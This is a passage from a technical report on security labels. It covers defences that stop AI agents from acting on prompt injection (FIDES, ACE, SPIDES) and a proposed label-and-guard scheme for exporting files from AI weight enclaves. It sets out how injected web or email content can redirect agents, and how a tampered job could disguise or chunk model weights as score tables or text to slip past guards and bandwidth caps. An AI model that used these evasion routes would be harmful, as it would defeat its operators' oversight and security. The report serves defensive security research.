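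FIDES reduces label creep by keeping some data out of the model's context. When a tool returns data that would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still call a tool to send the variable's contents to the manager. If the data has to be read, a second model without access to tools reads it and puts its answer in another variable. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context allows more flexible control.

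The second model can also answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. FIDES can record this form in the answer's label. A policy may then accept a yes or no derived from an untrusted email because the answer carries only one bit. This is declassification based on how much information an output can carry, regardless of its content. The version that Costa and colleagues tested did not include this feature because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

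### How well label tracking has worked in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES by pairing each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with every attack for the same setting, out of 36 attacks in total. With the rules off, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent and 21 against FIDES, but none succeeded against either once the rules were on. The benchmark's automatic scoring still counted a few successes, but the researchers inspected these and found cases such as an attack that the rules had blocked.

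*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) checks the labels before the agent acts. It writes a plan based only on the user's request, then chooses an app for each step and compares the labels along the data's whole path. ACE rejects a plan that would load bank details labelled "financial" and pass them to an email app cleared only for "personal" data. By contrast, FIDES finds a forbidden step only when the agent reaches it.

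*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of FIDES to agents that use a web browser. One page may contain a shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number, so a single label for the page would be too coarse. SPIDES relies on website operators to label each element of a page. The software around the model stores these labels without passing them to the model, and any action that breaks a rule needs the user's approval.

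| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, 97 tasks and 36 attacks | none | 41–59%, depending on the setting | the researchers |
| ACE | InjecAgent, 1,054 cases with 52 attacker apps | none | 75.2% with the best pair of models | the user |
| SPIDES | MicroNet, 56 tasks and 56 attacks on 28 simulated websites | none | 67.1–86.1%, depending on the model | website operators |

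The completion rates are not comparable because the tasks and models differ. Even within one test, the rate depends heavily on the model. ACE completed only 47.2% of its cases when GPT-4o did both stages of the planning. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES against the strongest attacker. Whenever a model read untrusted content, the attacker chose the model's response, so the result does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation. Under the same conditions, between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that asks for approval when data moves between websites. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals for each completed task. The researchers assumed that the user always recognises an unsafe request, but a real user may miss one after clicking "approve" many times.

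The zeros in the table are weaker evidence for labels than they appear. In the FIDES test, the researchers labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, so no attack could come from a wrongly trusted source. ACE stopped the attacks in its test by never showing an app's output to a model, which would have worked without any secrecy labels. Li and colleagues warn that if a user fails to label a source properly, ACE will not detect a leak from it. In SPIDES, an unlabelled element on a trusted website counts as trusted and public, so an operator who forgets to label a page of private messages leaves them unprotected.

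FIDES also tracks only the direct movement of data, so an observer who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about the secrets it has read. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because the stricter alternative, non-interference, would essentially bar an agent that might have read a secret from using any tool with publicly visible effects.

### Labels that depend on the model's cooperation

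Developers can instead write a label into the text of a message and rely on the model to follow it. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) found that strong warnings made agents less likely to act on malicious messages, but forged sender details weakened the effect.

In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow rules about who may see which company data and improved their performance by up to 21.7%. But, as with Microsoft's Copilot, the same software still reads the data and decides who may have it. Training may reduce the model's mistakes, but a guard still needs a label that those mistakes can't change.

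### When the model's weights are secret

FIDES treats the model as public, so the model adds nothing to an answer's label. An AI laboratory that keeps its weights secret cannot do the same. With ⊔ for the operation that combines labels, strict propagation gives

label(answer) = label(context) ⊔ label(weights).

Every answer depends on the model's weights, so it gets at least their label. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris" gets at least the same label as the weights file. A guard that must keep the weights inside the laboratory would then block every answer, and the laboratory could not offer the model to anyone.

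The strict rule is based on a true premise, that a model's answers reveal something about its weights. A model with different weights would give different answers, so non-interference is impossible for any useful model. Someone who collects enough answers can also train another model to imitate the first. But the single answer "Paris" reveals almost nothing about the weights, and nobody could use it to run a copy of the model.

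The laboratory can treat running the model as a declassifying transformation. The component that runs the model would have permission to remove the weights' tag from an answer, but no other tag. If the context included a confidential test plan, the answer would keep the plan's label. If the weights' tag were the only restriction, the answer could go to the user.

The conditions for the vehicle total apply here too. Someone has to show that the component runs the model and does nothing else, because it has the whole weights file in memory and an altered version could hide pieces of that file in the wording of its answers.

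Limiting the volume of output helps protect the weights, but much less when the output is text than when it is numbers. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and a tampered component can hide 40 bytes in each answer. Sending out the whole file would take 25 billion answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would produce that many in 250 days, if the attacker could collect them all. A test score with one decimal place, from 0.0 to 100.0, has 1,001 possible values and carries about 10 bits, so sending the file would take about 800 billion scores. Releasing a score therefore hardly endangers the weights, though the laboratory may still want to keep the score itself secret.

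The rules for agents don't transfer directly to the release of model weights, because they guard against outsiders who plant text for the agent to read. When nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, SPIDES lets it enter confidential data into a form on any website, on the assumption that the user intended this. Zverev and colleagues can assume this because they trust the model and the software around it. If a laboratory is worried about tampering with that software, the absence of untrusted text in the agent's context doesn't justify releasing the weights.

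The laboratory must still keep the weights' label on some of the files it computes from them. For example, a program that rounds each weight to fewer digits may produce a file a quarter of the original's size, but anyone who obtains that file can run the model, so it needs the same label as the original.

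## What inside a weight enclave needs a label, and what should the label say?

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for weight enclaves, the isolated zones where a laboratory uses its model weights. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels that RAND (2024) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A laboratory at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

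The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. It describes what laboratories would have to build, not systems they already run. The task force behind it wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Current best practice at leading laboratories falls short of that level, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

### Leaving the enclave and leaving the network

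The design's outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network but can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Inside the network are one or more weight enclaves, each within an inner boundary and housed in a single facility. An enclave holds the models a laboratory has decided need SL5 protection, called "covered models", and the systems that need direct access to their weights. Those systems handle training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to get answers) and interpretability research (studying the model's internal workings).

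An enclave may run only software that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and try out code interactively inside it. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large to send within that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Two enclaves may not have a direct network link.

The cap works because weights are far larger than most of what a researcher needs from an enclave. RAND put the size of a frontier model's weights at terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap depends on this difference, and that a laboratory needs other controls if its outputs are not much smaller than its models. They do not set an exact limit. To keep legitimate traffic small, they suggest combining results inside the enclave or removing a model's "thinking tokens", the reasoning text it generates before answering.

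Suppose a model scores 71.4 on a test inside an enclave. If the score goes to a researcher's workstation elsewhere on the SL5 Network, it has crossed only the inner boundary. It is still in a guarded building, on a machine with no route to the internet. To publish the score, someone must also take it across the outer boundary, which requires a separate decision. A label that permits the first crossing should not automatically permit the second.

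Moving a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, out of the enclave is dangerous even if it only reaches the rest of the network, because the rules there are looser. For example, AI models may write experiments and run them there in confined environments before a person has fully reviewed the code. The enclave's bandwidth cap would also no longer apply to the checkpoint.

### The draft has no rules on labels

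Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as an overlay, a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. For each control, they quote NIST's text and then add their own requirements for SL5. Labels appear only in the quoted text, where NIST mentions trustworthy mechanisms for reassigning them.

The added flow-control settings apply only to incoming data. All external data must wait in a staging area while software screens it for adversarial content, such as poisoned training data or text designed to make a model ignore its rules. People then review what the software quarantines. One of the NIST controls here could also apply to outgoing data. It calls for checking transfers between domains for "unsanctioned information". NIST's examples include information inappropriate for release from the source network, but Thiergart and colleagues limit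 the term to adversarial content for SL5.

The outbound rules are in the section on system and communications protection. Besides the bandwidth cap, they include tracking bandwidth use, looking for unusual traffic and for data hidden inside other data, and processing outputs before they leave the enclave. None of these involves labels either. The cap limits how many bytes leave but not which ones, so a short description of a secret training method can pass as easily as a test score.

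The omission does not mean the task force has rejected labels. Version 0.1 concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips with new security features. A laboratory can introduce labels much faster. The complete standard will also build on the US Defense Department's requirements for classified cloud systems, known as Impact Level 6.

### SenL levels grade people's access

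The draft has a five-step sensitivity scale (SenL), but it grades jobs and the people who hold them. A laboratory assigns every position a level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custody of the weights. The level determines how thoroughly the laboratory vets and monitors the holder. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The draft refers to a separate SenL Framework Document for detailed definitions.

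In the terms of NATO's label standard, a SenL level resembles a clearance, and a guard needs a label on the file to compare with it. The SenL level of the person who created the file can't serve as that label, because a weight custodian at SenL-5 can write a canteen rota as well as save a checkpoint. The laboratory therefore needs a separate scale for files, and a rule that states which SenL level a person needs for each step on that scale.

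### Why thieves want weights and insights

RAND called a model's weights the crown jewels of an AI organisation. A thief who has them needs only computing power to run the model and the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND cited an estimate that running the model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. These figures date from 2024, but a thief still avoids the cost of training.

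A laboratory also has to protect what it knows about building models. Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers this knowledge. An algorithmic insight is a new technique that makes AI systems better or cheaper, such as a training method or a way of selecting data. A thief with enough computers, data and engineers can use a stolen insight in every model they build afterwards, though they can't run it as they could a stolen model.

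One of the report's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published could have made all their own models more useful, even though the theft would not have given them a working model.

Weights and insights also differ in size. Participants in a workshop for the 2026 report said that some of the most important insights, such as the attention mechanism at the core of today's language models, could leak if someone overheard a phone call. A bandwidth cap that would make a terabyte of weights take years to copy out would let such an insight through in a fraction of a second. Labels therefore matter most for small files, which the cap does little to protect.

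### Default labels for eight kinds of artifact

The labels in this part are a proposal and do not come from RAND or the SL5 draft. They use the levels internal, restricted and highly restricted, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give as examples of a classification policy. The labels' restrictive categories are MODEL (covered models), RESEARCH (AI research and software) and OUTPUT (model outputs), which follow the draft's list of critical assets. The draft also lists inputs, but they have no category here because its screening rules already cover them.

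MODEL and RESEARCH need to be separate because a laboratory may protect them differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that aims to protect its weights at the fourth of their five levels but its insights only at the second.

Under strict propagation, everything a job writes after reading the weights starts with the weights' label. The weights are highly restricted and belong to both MODEL and RESEARCH, since they can reveal some of the techniques used to create them. Software the laboratory has approved for a particular task may then give some kinds of file a lower label.

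| Artifact | What a thief could do or learn | Default label | Lower label that approved software may assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | run the model, adapt it, infer its architecture | highly restricted; MODEL, RESEARCH | none |
| Optimizer state | resume training from a stolen checkpoint, learn about the training method | highly restricted; MODEL, RESEARCH | none |
| Gradients | bring an older copy of the weights up to date, recover some training data | highly restricted; MODEL, RESEARCH | none |
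| Activations | calculate parts of the weights, recover text that the model processed | highly restricted; MODEL, RESEARCH | none |
| Model outputs | train an imitation, read new research ideas | highly restricted; MODEL, RESEARCH | restricted; OUTPUT, RESEARCH |
| Logs | learn training settings and data sources, read fragments of prompts | highly restricted; MODEL, RESEARCH | restricted; RESEARCH (fixed fields only) |
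| Evaluation scores | learn how capable the model is and which changes improved it | highly restricted; MODEL, RESEARCH | restricted; RESEARCH |
| Research code | build comparable models | highly restricted; RESEARCH | none; its owner may lower the label |

**Gradients** are the numbers that tell a training program how to change each weight. In the simplest form of training, each step is

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

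A thief who has the old weights, the step size and the gradient can calculate the new weights. If a laboratory fine-tunes a model that anyone can download, the thief already has the starting weights, so a complete set of gradients would be worth as much as the finished model.

Gradients may also need to leave an enclave for legitimate reasons. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of training spread over several sites that exchange gradients once a day on physical media. The label would have to allow the gradients into the other enclaves but not onto the wider network.

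**The optimizer state** is the training program's record of recent gradients, often two numbers for each weight. A thief can't run a model from it alone, but with a stolen checkpoint can use it to continue training where the laboratory stopped. It should therefore have the same label as the checkpoint.

**Activations** are the numbers a model computes between receiving a text and producing an answer. They look harmless because they describe one text at a time, but many parts of a model simply multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights W to get a list of results y:

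y = Wx.

If the table has n columns, a thief can in principle calculate all of W from n pairs of x and y, provided the inputs are independent. A table with 10,000 columns would take 10,000 pairs. The model produces one pair for each token it reads, so at about three words for every four tokens, a text of 7,500 words would be enough. A file of activations from an interpretability experiment can therefore amount to a copy of part of the model. Researchers will still want to take summaries out of the enclave, such as one number for how strongly the model reacts to a topic, and each type of summary would need its own approval.

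**Model outputs** are a critical asset in the draft because a thief can use them to train an imitation, and they can also contain insights. Thiergart and colleagues expect laboratories to use covered models to automate AI research, and they suggest sending high-level experiment plans out of the enclave for less capable models to carry out. If a model invented the technique in a plan, no document in its context has a RESEARCH label for it, so tracking labels from the context would miss it. Outputs should therefore carry the RESEARCH category unless a person removes it.

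Logs are the hardest artifacts to label by type because programmers can write anything in them. An error message may include a fragment of a prompt, the name of a dataset or a setting from an unpublished training method. Approved software could assign a lower label to a log that contains only fixed fields, such as a time, a job number and a success or failure code. Free text should keep the default label.

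**Evaluation scores** reveal almost nothing about individual weights, but a list of 200 scores from training runs that each used a different technique would show a competitor which techniques worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from published benchmark results. The MODEL category is therefore removed from a score's label, but RESEARCH stays.

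**Research code** does not inherit the weights' label because people write it outside the enclaves. Its owner has to grade it, and file size does not indicate how sensitive it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The owner can grade the code more usefully by asking how many other models the technique would improve and how soon somebody else is likely to discover it.

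Even with a correct label on every file, a guard could stop the code and documents that contain a training recipe, but not a developer who describes it at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decided against matching security measures to types of insight because the same recipe can exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories.

### A minimal label

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include labels in the third of their five levels of protection for insights, which is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. At that level, a laboratory formally classifies its insights and tags sensitive files with their compartment, sensitivity and handling rules. The operating system uses the tags to block actions such as copying a file to an unapproved cloud service. The fourth level adds copies of data that expire, and software in the core of the operating system that tracks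 files containing marked data. The levels are cumulative, so the fifth includes all of these measures. The levels are benchmarks for comparison and do not specify the fields of a label.

The following label is a proposal with eight fields. The values are invented.

| Field | What it states | Checkpoint | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | the rules that give the label its meaning | LAB-ENCLAVE-1 | LAB-ENCLAVE-1 |
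| Level | how sensitive the file is | highly restricted | restricted |
| Asset category | which kinds of critical asset it could reveal | MODEL, RESEARCH | RESEARCH |
| Source model | the model it comes from | M7 | M7 |
| Producing job | the job that wrote it | train-0412 | eval-0933 |
| Permitted destinations | where it may go | enclave A, enclave B | enclave A, SL5 Network |
| Size limit | the largest file the label may cover | 2 terabytes | 1 kilobyte |
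| Expiry | when the label stops permitting transfers | after 30 days | after 7 days |

The permitted destinations work like a release list. The score may go to the researcher's workstation because the list includes the SL5 Network, but not into a published paper, because the list doesn't include the outside world. To publish it, the researcher needs a new label from somebody with authority to release results. The checkpoint may go to enclave B, but it is too large for the bandwidth cap, so it has to travel on encrypted media.

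The size limit catches crude mislabelling. If a faulty job attached the score's label to a two-terabyte checkpoint, the guard could reject the file without reading it. But a malicious job could label one kilobyte of the weights as a score, and that file would pass the size check. The guard therefore also needs to check that any file labelled as a score has the right format, and to limit how many of these files leave the enclave.

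Naming the producing job in the label lets an investigator identify the program and settings that created a file. If the laboratory discovers that job eval-0933 ran faulty software, it can find every file the job wrote and withdraw its label.

Naming the source model in the label also helps when the laboratory changes how it protects a model. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once an organisation has published them. If the laboratory published M7, it could find every checkpoint of M7 and issue new labels without the MODEL category. It could also tighten the labels if tests showed M7 to be more dangerous than expected. The label on a file that draws on two models should name both, because publishing one doesn't make the other public.

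An expiry date should end the permission to move a file but leave its restrictions in place. The checkpoint is just as sensitive on day 31 as on day 30, but a guard should block any transfer until somebody renews the label. Expiry also limits how long an attacker can reuse an old label that the laboratory has replaced. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A file in the RESEARCH category could therefore also have a review date, when its owner decides whether it still needs the same level.

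A laboratory could write most of this label in NATO's format. The policy and level have their own fields, the asset categories would be restrictive categories, and the permitted destinations would be permissive ones. The source model and producing job could be informational categories, but the size limit and expiry can't, because they affect the guard's decision. The laboratory would have to put the size limit and expiry in separate metadata, bind that metadata and the label to the file, and use a guard that enforces both.

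## How could enclave labels be applied and checked when an artifact leaves?

A laboratory that has chosen its labels also needs a component inside the weight enclave to attach them and a guard at the boundary to check them. The SL5 draft has no rules for either, so the procedure here is a proposal. Its parts already exist, mostly in software security tools. People decide in advance what each kind of job may send out, and software labels the individual files.

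### From an approved job to a signed label

Suppose a laboratory wants to run its model M7 on 100 tests and send the scores to a researcher outside the enclave. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Approve the job.** Two people review the code and list the types of file that may leave. For each type, they enter a format, a label, a size limit and the permitted destinations in a register.
2. **Run it.** The enclave starts the job in an empty workspace and issues an attestation, which is signed evidence of the hardware and code in use.
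3. **Label the output.** A small, separate labelling service compares the attested code with the register, and each file with the format entered for it. If both match, the service signs the label from the register.
4. **Restrict everything else.** Any other file gets the top label, which is highly restricted with the categories MODEL and RESEARCH.
5. **Check at the boundary.** The guard checks the signature, label, format, size and destination of each file.

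The register entry for the scores might look like this, with invented values:

```
code           hash 9d41
output         100 rows, each with a test number and a score from 0.0 to 100.0
label          restricted; RESEARCH
size limit     1 kilobyte
daily limit    20 tables
destinations   enclave A, SL5 Network
```

This entry is a downgrade rule because it gives the scores a lower label than the weights. The reviewers therefore make the procedure's only judgement about sensitivity. They must establish that the code writes only scores, and that 20 such tables a day reveal little enough to justify the lower label.

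Gjertsen's single-level modules can also safely label their output automatically, because they have never held anything more sensitive than the label indicates. An evaluation job has the whole model in memory, so the lower label on its output depends on a reviewed program and a narrow format, which are a weaker basis for trusting the label.

Neither the job nor the model should choose the label, since a fault in either could then produce a false one. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for recording how software was built, has a similar rule. At its highest build level, user-written steps must have no access to the signing key, and the build platform must generate or verify the fields of the record. However, SLSA lets the user's steps supply the hash of the finished file. The labelling service should not allow this, because a job could submit a table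 of scores for labelling but supply the hash of a file of model weights.

The service should also write the outgoing table itself. It can read the 100 scores, put them in a new file with a standard layout, and then hash and sign that file. This way, the job can't control the spacing or add text at the end. The empty workspace also prevents a training job from leaving pieces of a checkpoint for an evaluation job to pick up.

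Anyone who controls the labelling service can sign any label. Similarly, SLSA's highest build level does not cover a malicious insider who compromises the build platform. The SL5 draft requires two people, including at least one weight custodian, to authorise operations on weights. A laboratory could apply the same rule to changes to the register and the labelling service.

### What the existing parts sign

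*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing AI models. The signer lists every file in a model with its hash, then signs the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The format has a section for custom fields, which would be an obvious place for a security label, but support for that section was still to come in 2025.

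Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool for signing models this way. A training job gets a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the signature. The log makes it harder for a rogue insider to release a model in the company's name unnoticed. A laboratory could keep a private log of labels and look for any that don't match an approved job. But adoption has been uneven. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still manual.

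in-toto is a more general framework for signed claims about software. As in-toto's *Statement layer specification* explains, each statement contains the hashes of the files it covers, the type of claim and the claim itself. A laboratory could define "security label" as a new type of claim. The project describes its framework as still under development. SLSA, now at version 1.2, recommends an in-toto format for its own provenance, a record of which platform built a file, and from what.

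Attestation by the chips themselves is harder to deploy. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. As a machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before passing control to it. The processor signs a report of these hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The recipient compares them with the expected hashes, which anyone can calculate by rebuilding the software from its public source code. The report also includes a new public key that the enclave creates at start-up. If the labelling service ran in such an enclave and signed with the matching private key, the guard could confirm that the labels came from the approved program.

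Trask and colleagues used attestation in a pilot in which Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered secret test questions inside an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip. The design kept the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators, who received only overall results. An attestation identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. If the software allows remote login, for example, an administrator could change the code after the processor has signed the hashes.

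A laboratory could currently attest an evaluation job much more easily than a large training run. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the technology as limited to one GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. In August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs in one system. But Thiergart and colleagues note that these chips still rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for more research on remote code attestation.

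None of these signatures contains a judgement about sensitivity. Suppose a training job, train-0412, crashes and saves a debug archive that includes fragments of the weights. Every signature on the archive could be genuine:

| Part | What it signs | What it would prove about the archive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | a list of files and their hashes | the laboratory signed it and nobody has changed it |
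| in-toto statement | file hashes and a claim about the files | the signer made that claim |
| SLSA provenance | the platform, inputs, settings and output hash | train-0412 wrote it |
| Accelerator attestation | hashes of the software on the machine | the approved code was loaded |

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against automatically treating such records as proof of human authority or system safety. The labelling service can use the records to find the right entry in the register, but people have to decide what the entry permits.

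### A table of scores and a debug archive

The score table and the debug archive now arrive at the guard, both addressed to a workstation on the SL5 Network. The guard's release policy allows labels up to restricted, with the categories RESEARCH and OUTPUT. It also caps files sent over the network at 2 megabytes.

| Check | Table of scores | Debug archive |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | valid | valid |
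| Label | restricted; RESEARCH: allowed | highly restricted; MODEL, RESEARCH: blocked |
| Format | 100 rows of valid scores: allowed | no approved format: blocked |
| Size | under 1 kilobyte: allowed | 3 gigabytes: blocked |
| Destination | the SL5 Network is on the list: allowed | only enclave A is on the list: blocked |
| Result | released | stopped |

The guard can stop the archive as soon as the label check fails. The archive got the top label because nobody had registered a debug archive as an output of train-0412. The labelling service didn't have to detect the weights inside, which a content checker might have missed.

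An engineer still needs to find out why the job crashed. Inside the enclave, she can run an approved analysis job that reads the archive and sends out only an error code, a line number and the amount of memory in use.

### The same archive, declared as scores

Suppose the training job has been tampered with and has permission to send out score tables. It names the archive "scores" and submits it as a score table. The labelling service tries to read 100 scores, fails, and assigns the top label, so the guard's label check stops the archive as before.

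The archive can get past the label check only if there is a second failure. Suppose a bug makes the labelling service accept the declared type without reading the file. The service then signs the label "restricted; RESEARCH" for three gigabytes of weights and other data. The signature is valid, the guard's policy allows the label, and the destination is on the list. Only the format and size checks can still stop the archive.

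An attacker could respond by cutting the archive into small pieces, or by writing each piece as a list of plausible scores:

| Check | Whole archive | Pieces of 1 kilobyte | Pieces written as scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | passes | passes | passes |
| Label | passes | passes | passes |
| Format | stops it | stops them | passes |
| Size | stops it | passes | passes |
| Destination | passes | passes | passes |

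The pieces written as scores pass all five checks, and would pass even if the labelling service had no bug. But at about 10 bits per score, a table of 100 scores can hold at most about 125 bytes of hidden data. Sending the archive would take 24 million tables, or over 3,000 years with a limit of 20 tables a day.

The guard's format check is useful because it is independent of the labelling service. If the two shared the same code for reading tables, a single bug could cause both to fail. The guard should therefore have its own copy of the format rules and separately written software to apply them.

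### Hidden content and the bandwidth limit

A file with a valid label can still contain hidden content, because the checks establish that it looks like a table of scores but not that the scores are true. A score of 71.4 may be M7's real result, or a tampered job may have written that number to encode part of the weights.

The laboratory could check scores by running the same job on a separate machine and comparing the two tables. This works best if runs without tampering give identical results, which requires a complete record of the software and settings. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 popular repositories of compressed AI models and found that none recorded everything their test required to recreate a file exactly. In a smaller trial, they recreated seven of eight files on one common type of processor after supplying two missing settings.

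Text is harder to check because a model can give different answers to the same question. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses the risk that a compromised server hides weight data in ordinary answers. It estimates how likely the claimed model is to have produced each token without tampering, and uses this to limit but not eliminate the data an attacker could hide.

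The laboratory therefore needs a limit on outgoing data that doesn't depend on labels, such as the hardware cap in the SL5 draft. A device that only counts bytes still works if someone steals the labelling key, a bug disables the format check, or reviewers wrongly approve a job. The limit should cover the enclave's total outgoing traffic, because an attacker could otherwise combine the allowances of many jobs.

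The time needed to send out the weights is

time = size of the weights ÷ (rate limit × share of the traffic that is stolen data).

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second. A thief who could use the entire connection would need about 116 days to send the weights. The limit alone is not enough protection against the attackers described in the SL5 draft, who may work for years.

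A thief who wants to avoid notice has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Suppose the enclave sends out reports of 2 megabytes each, and 1% of every report is hidden data. Each report carries 20 kilobytes of the weights, so the thief needs 50 million reports. Sending them at the same rate limit would take about 32 years. Strict formats reduce the share of traffic that can carry hidden data, and the bandwidth limit slows all traffic, so their effects multiply.

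Compression shortens these times, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns, so a laboratory should base its limit on the smallest copy still useful to a thief. If that copy were a quarter of the original size, the 116 days would fall to 29 and the 32 years to eight.

### Small secrets get through

The same arithmetic shows how little the limit does for a short secret:

| Secret | Illustrative size | Time at 100 kB per second | Reports needed if 1% is hidden data |
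|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 116 days | 50 million |
| Description of a training method | 2 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | 1 |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.0003 seconds | 1 |

Lowering the limit a thousandfold would mean that sending out the weights takes about 317 years, but sending out the training method would still take only 20 seconds. Even the narrow score tables offer little protection, because one table can hold three encryption keys, and 16 tables, less than a day's allowance, can hold the description of the training method.

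The better defence is to keep small secrets away from jobs that send data out. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips in an enclave to store keys in a dedicated component that the host computer can't access. An evaluation job doesn't need the training code, so the laboratory can leave it out of the job's workspace. The laboratory can't do this for a training job, which needs the training method to run.

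Limiting where artifacts can go adds some further protection. A key hidden in a score table can reach a workstation on the SL5 Network, but a thief would still have to get it past the outer boundary.

### The cost to research

Nevo acknowledges a trade-off between moving fast and securing AI systems, and recommends developing the tools now so that laboratories can use them quickly if they need them. The overhead depends heavily on the hardware. Trask and colleagues cite less than 5% for their kind of enclave. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), inference in a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary inference on a CPU and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU.

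The reviewers' time may matter more. Suppose an enclave produces 500 small files on each working day, and a person needs two minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes about 83 hours a week. If 480 of the files have approved types, people need to read only the other 20, which takes a little over three hours a week. But reviewing the code and format for a new type of file might take six hours:

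| New types of file per week | Hours of review per week |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15 |
| 10 | 63 |
| 14 | 87 |

The procedure saves a lot of work if researchers run the same evaluations repeatedly, but with 14 new types a week, it would take more work than reading every file.

Researchers also lose time waiting. Someone who studies a model's internal workings may want a different measurement after seeing one result. If that measurement needs a new type of file, she has to wait for approval, possibly several times a day. She could develop the measurement on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, where the SL5 draft allows quick experiments, and submit only the finished version for review. This wouldn't help if the behaviour she wants to study appears only in the protected model.

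Free text is a more serious problem because a register entry that allows "any text" would let through almost any secret. The laboratory could have protected models send out their experiment plans as forms, with fields such as a dataset number and a training rate chosen from a list. A person would need to read any plan that doesn't fit the form, and if the models work much faster than people, this human review would limit the pace of the research.

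### Are fixed formats and limits enough?

A laboratory could leave out labels and keep most of this protection. When the labelling service failed, the label check let the disguised archive through, and only the formats and limits stopped it. Without labels, the laboratory would not have to secure a labelling service, protect a signing key or worry about wrong labels. The guard could have a separate input for each approved job and apply that job's format to everything that arrives there. The Gemini pilot similarly relied on approved code and a restricted output. Each evaluation had one kind of result and one recipient, so a sensitivity label would have added little.

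Two files can have the same format but differ in sensitivity. For example, a table of M7's scores on a public mathematics test has the same format as a table of its scores at finding software vulnerabilities. Separate inputs could keep the two apart at the enclave's boundary. But once both tables are on the SL5 Network, a guard at the outer boundary can't tell from their format which one the laboratory is willing to publish. A signed label on each table would give the guard its source and sensitivity. The laboratory could instead store the same labels in a central register of file hashes.

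A laboratory that sends a few kinds of numerical results to a single network should therefore start with fixed formats and a bandwidth limit. Labels become worth adding when files with the same format need different treatment or have to cross another boundary later. Even then, the laboratory can't relax the formats or the limit, because a label alone would not have stopped the disguised archive.
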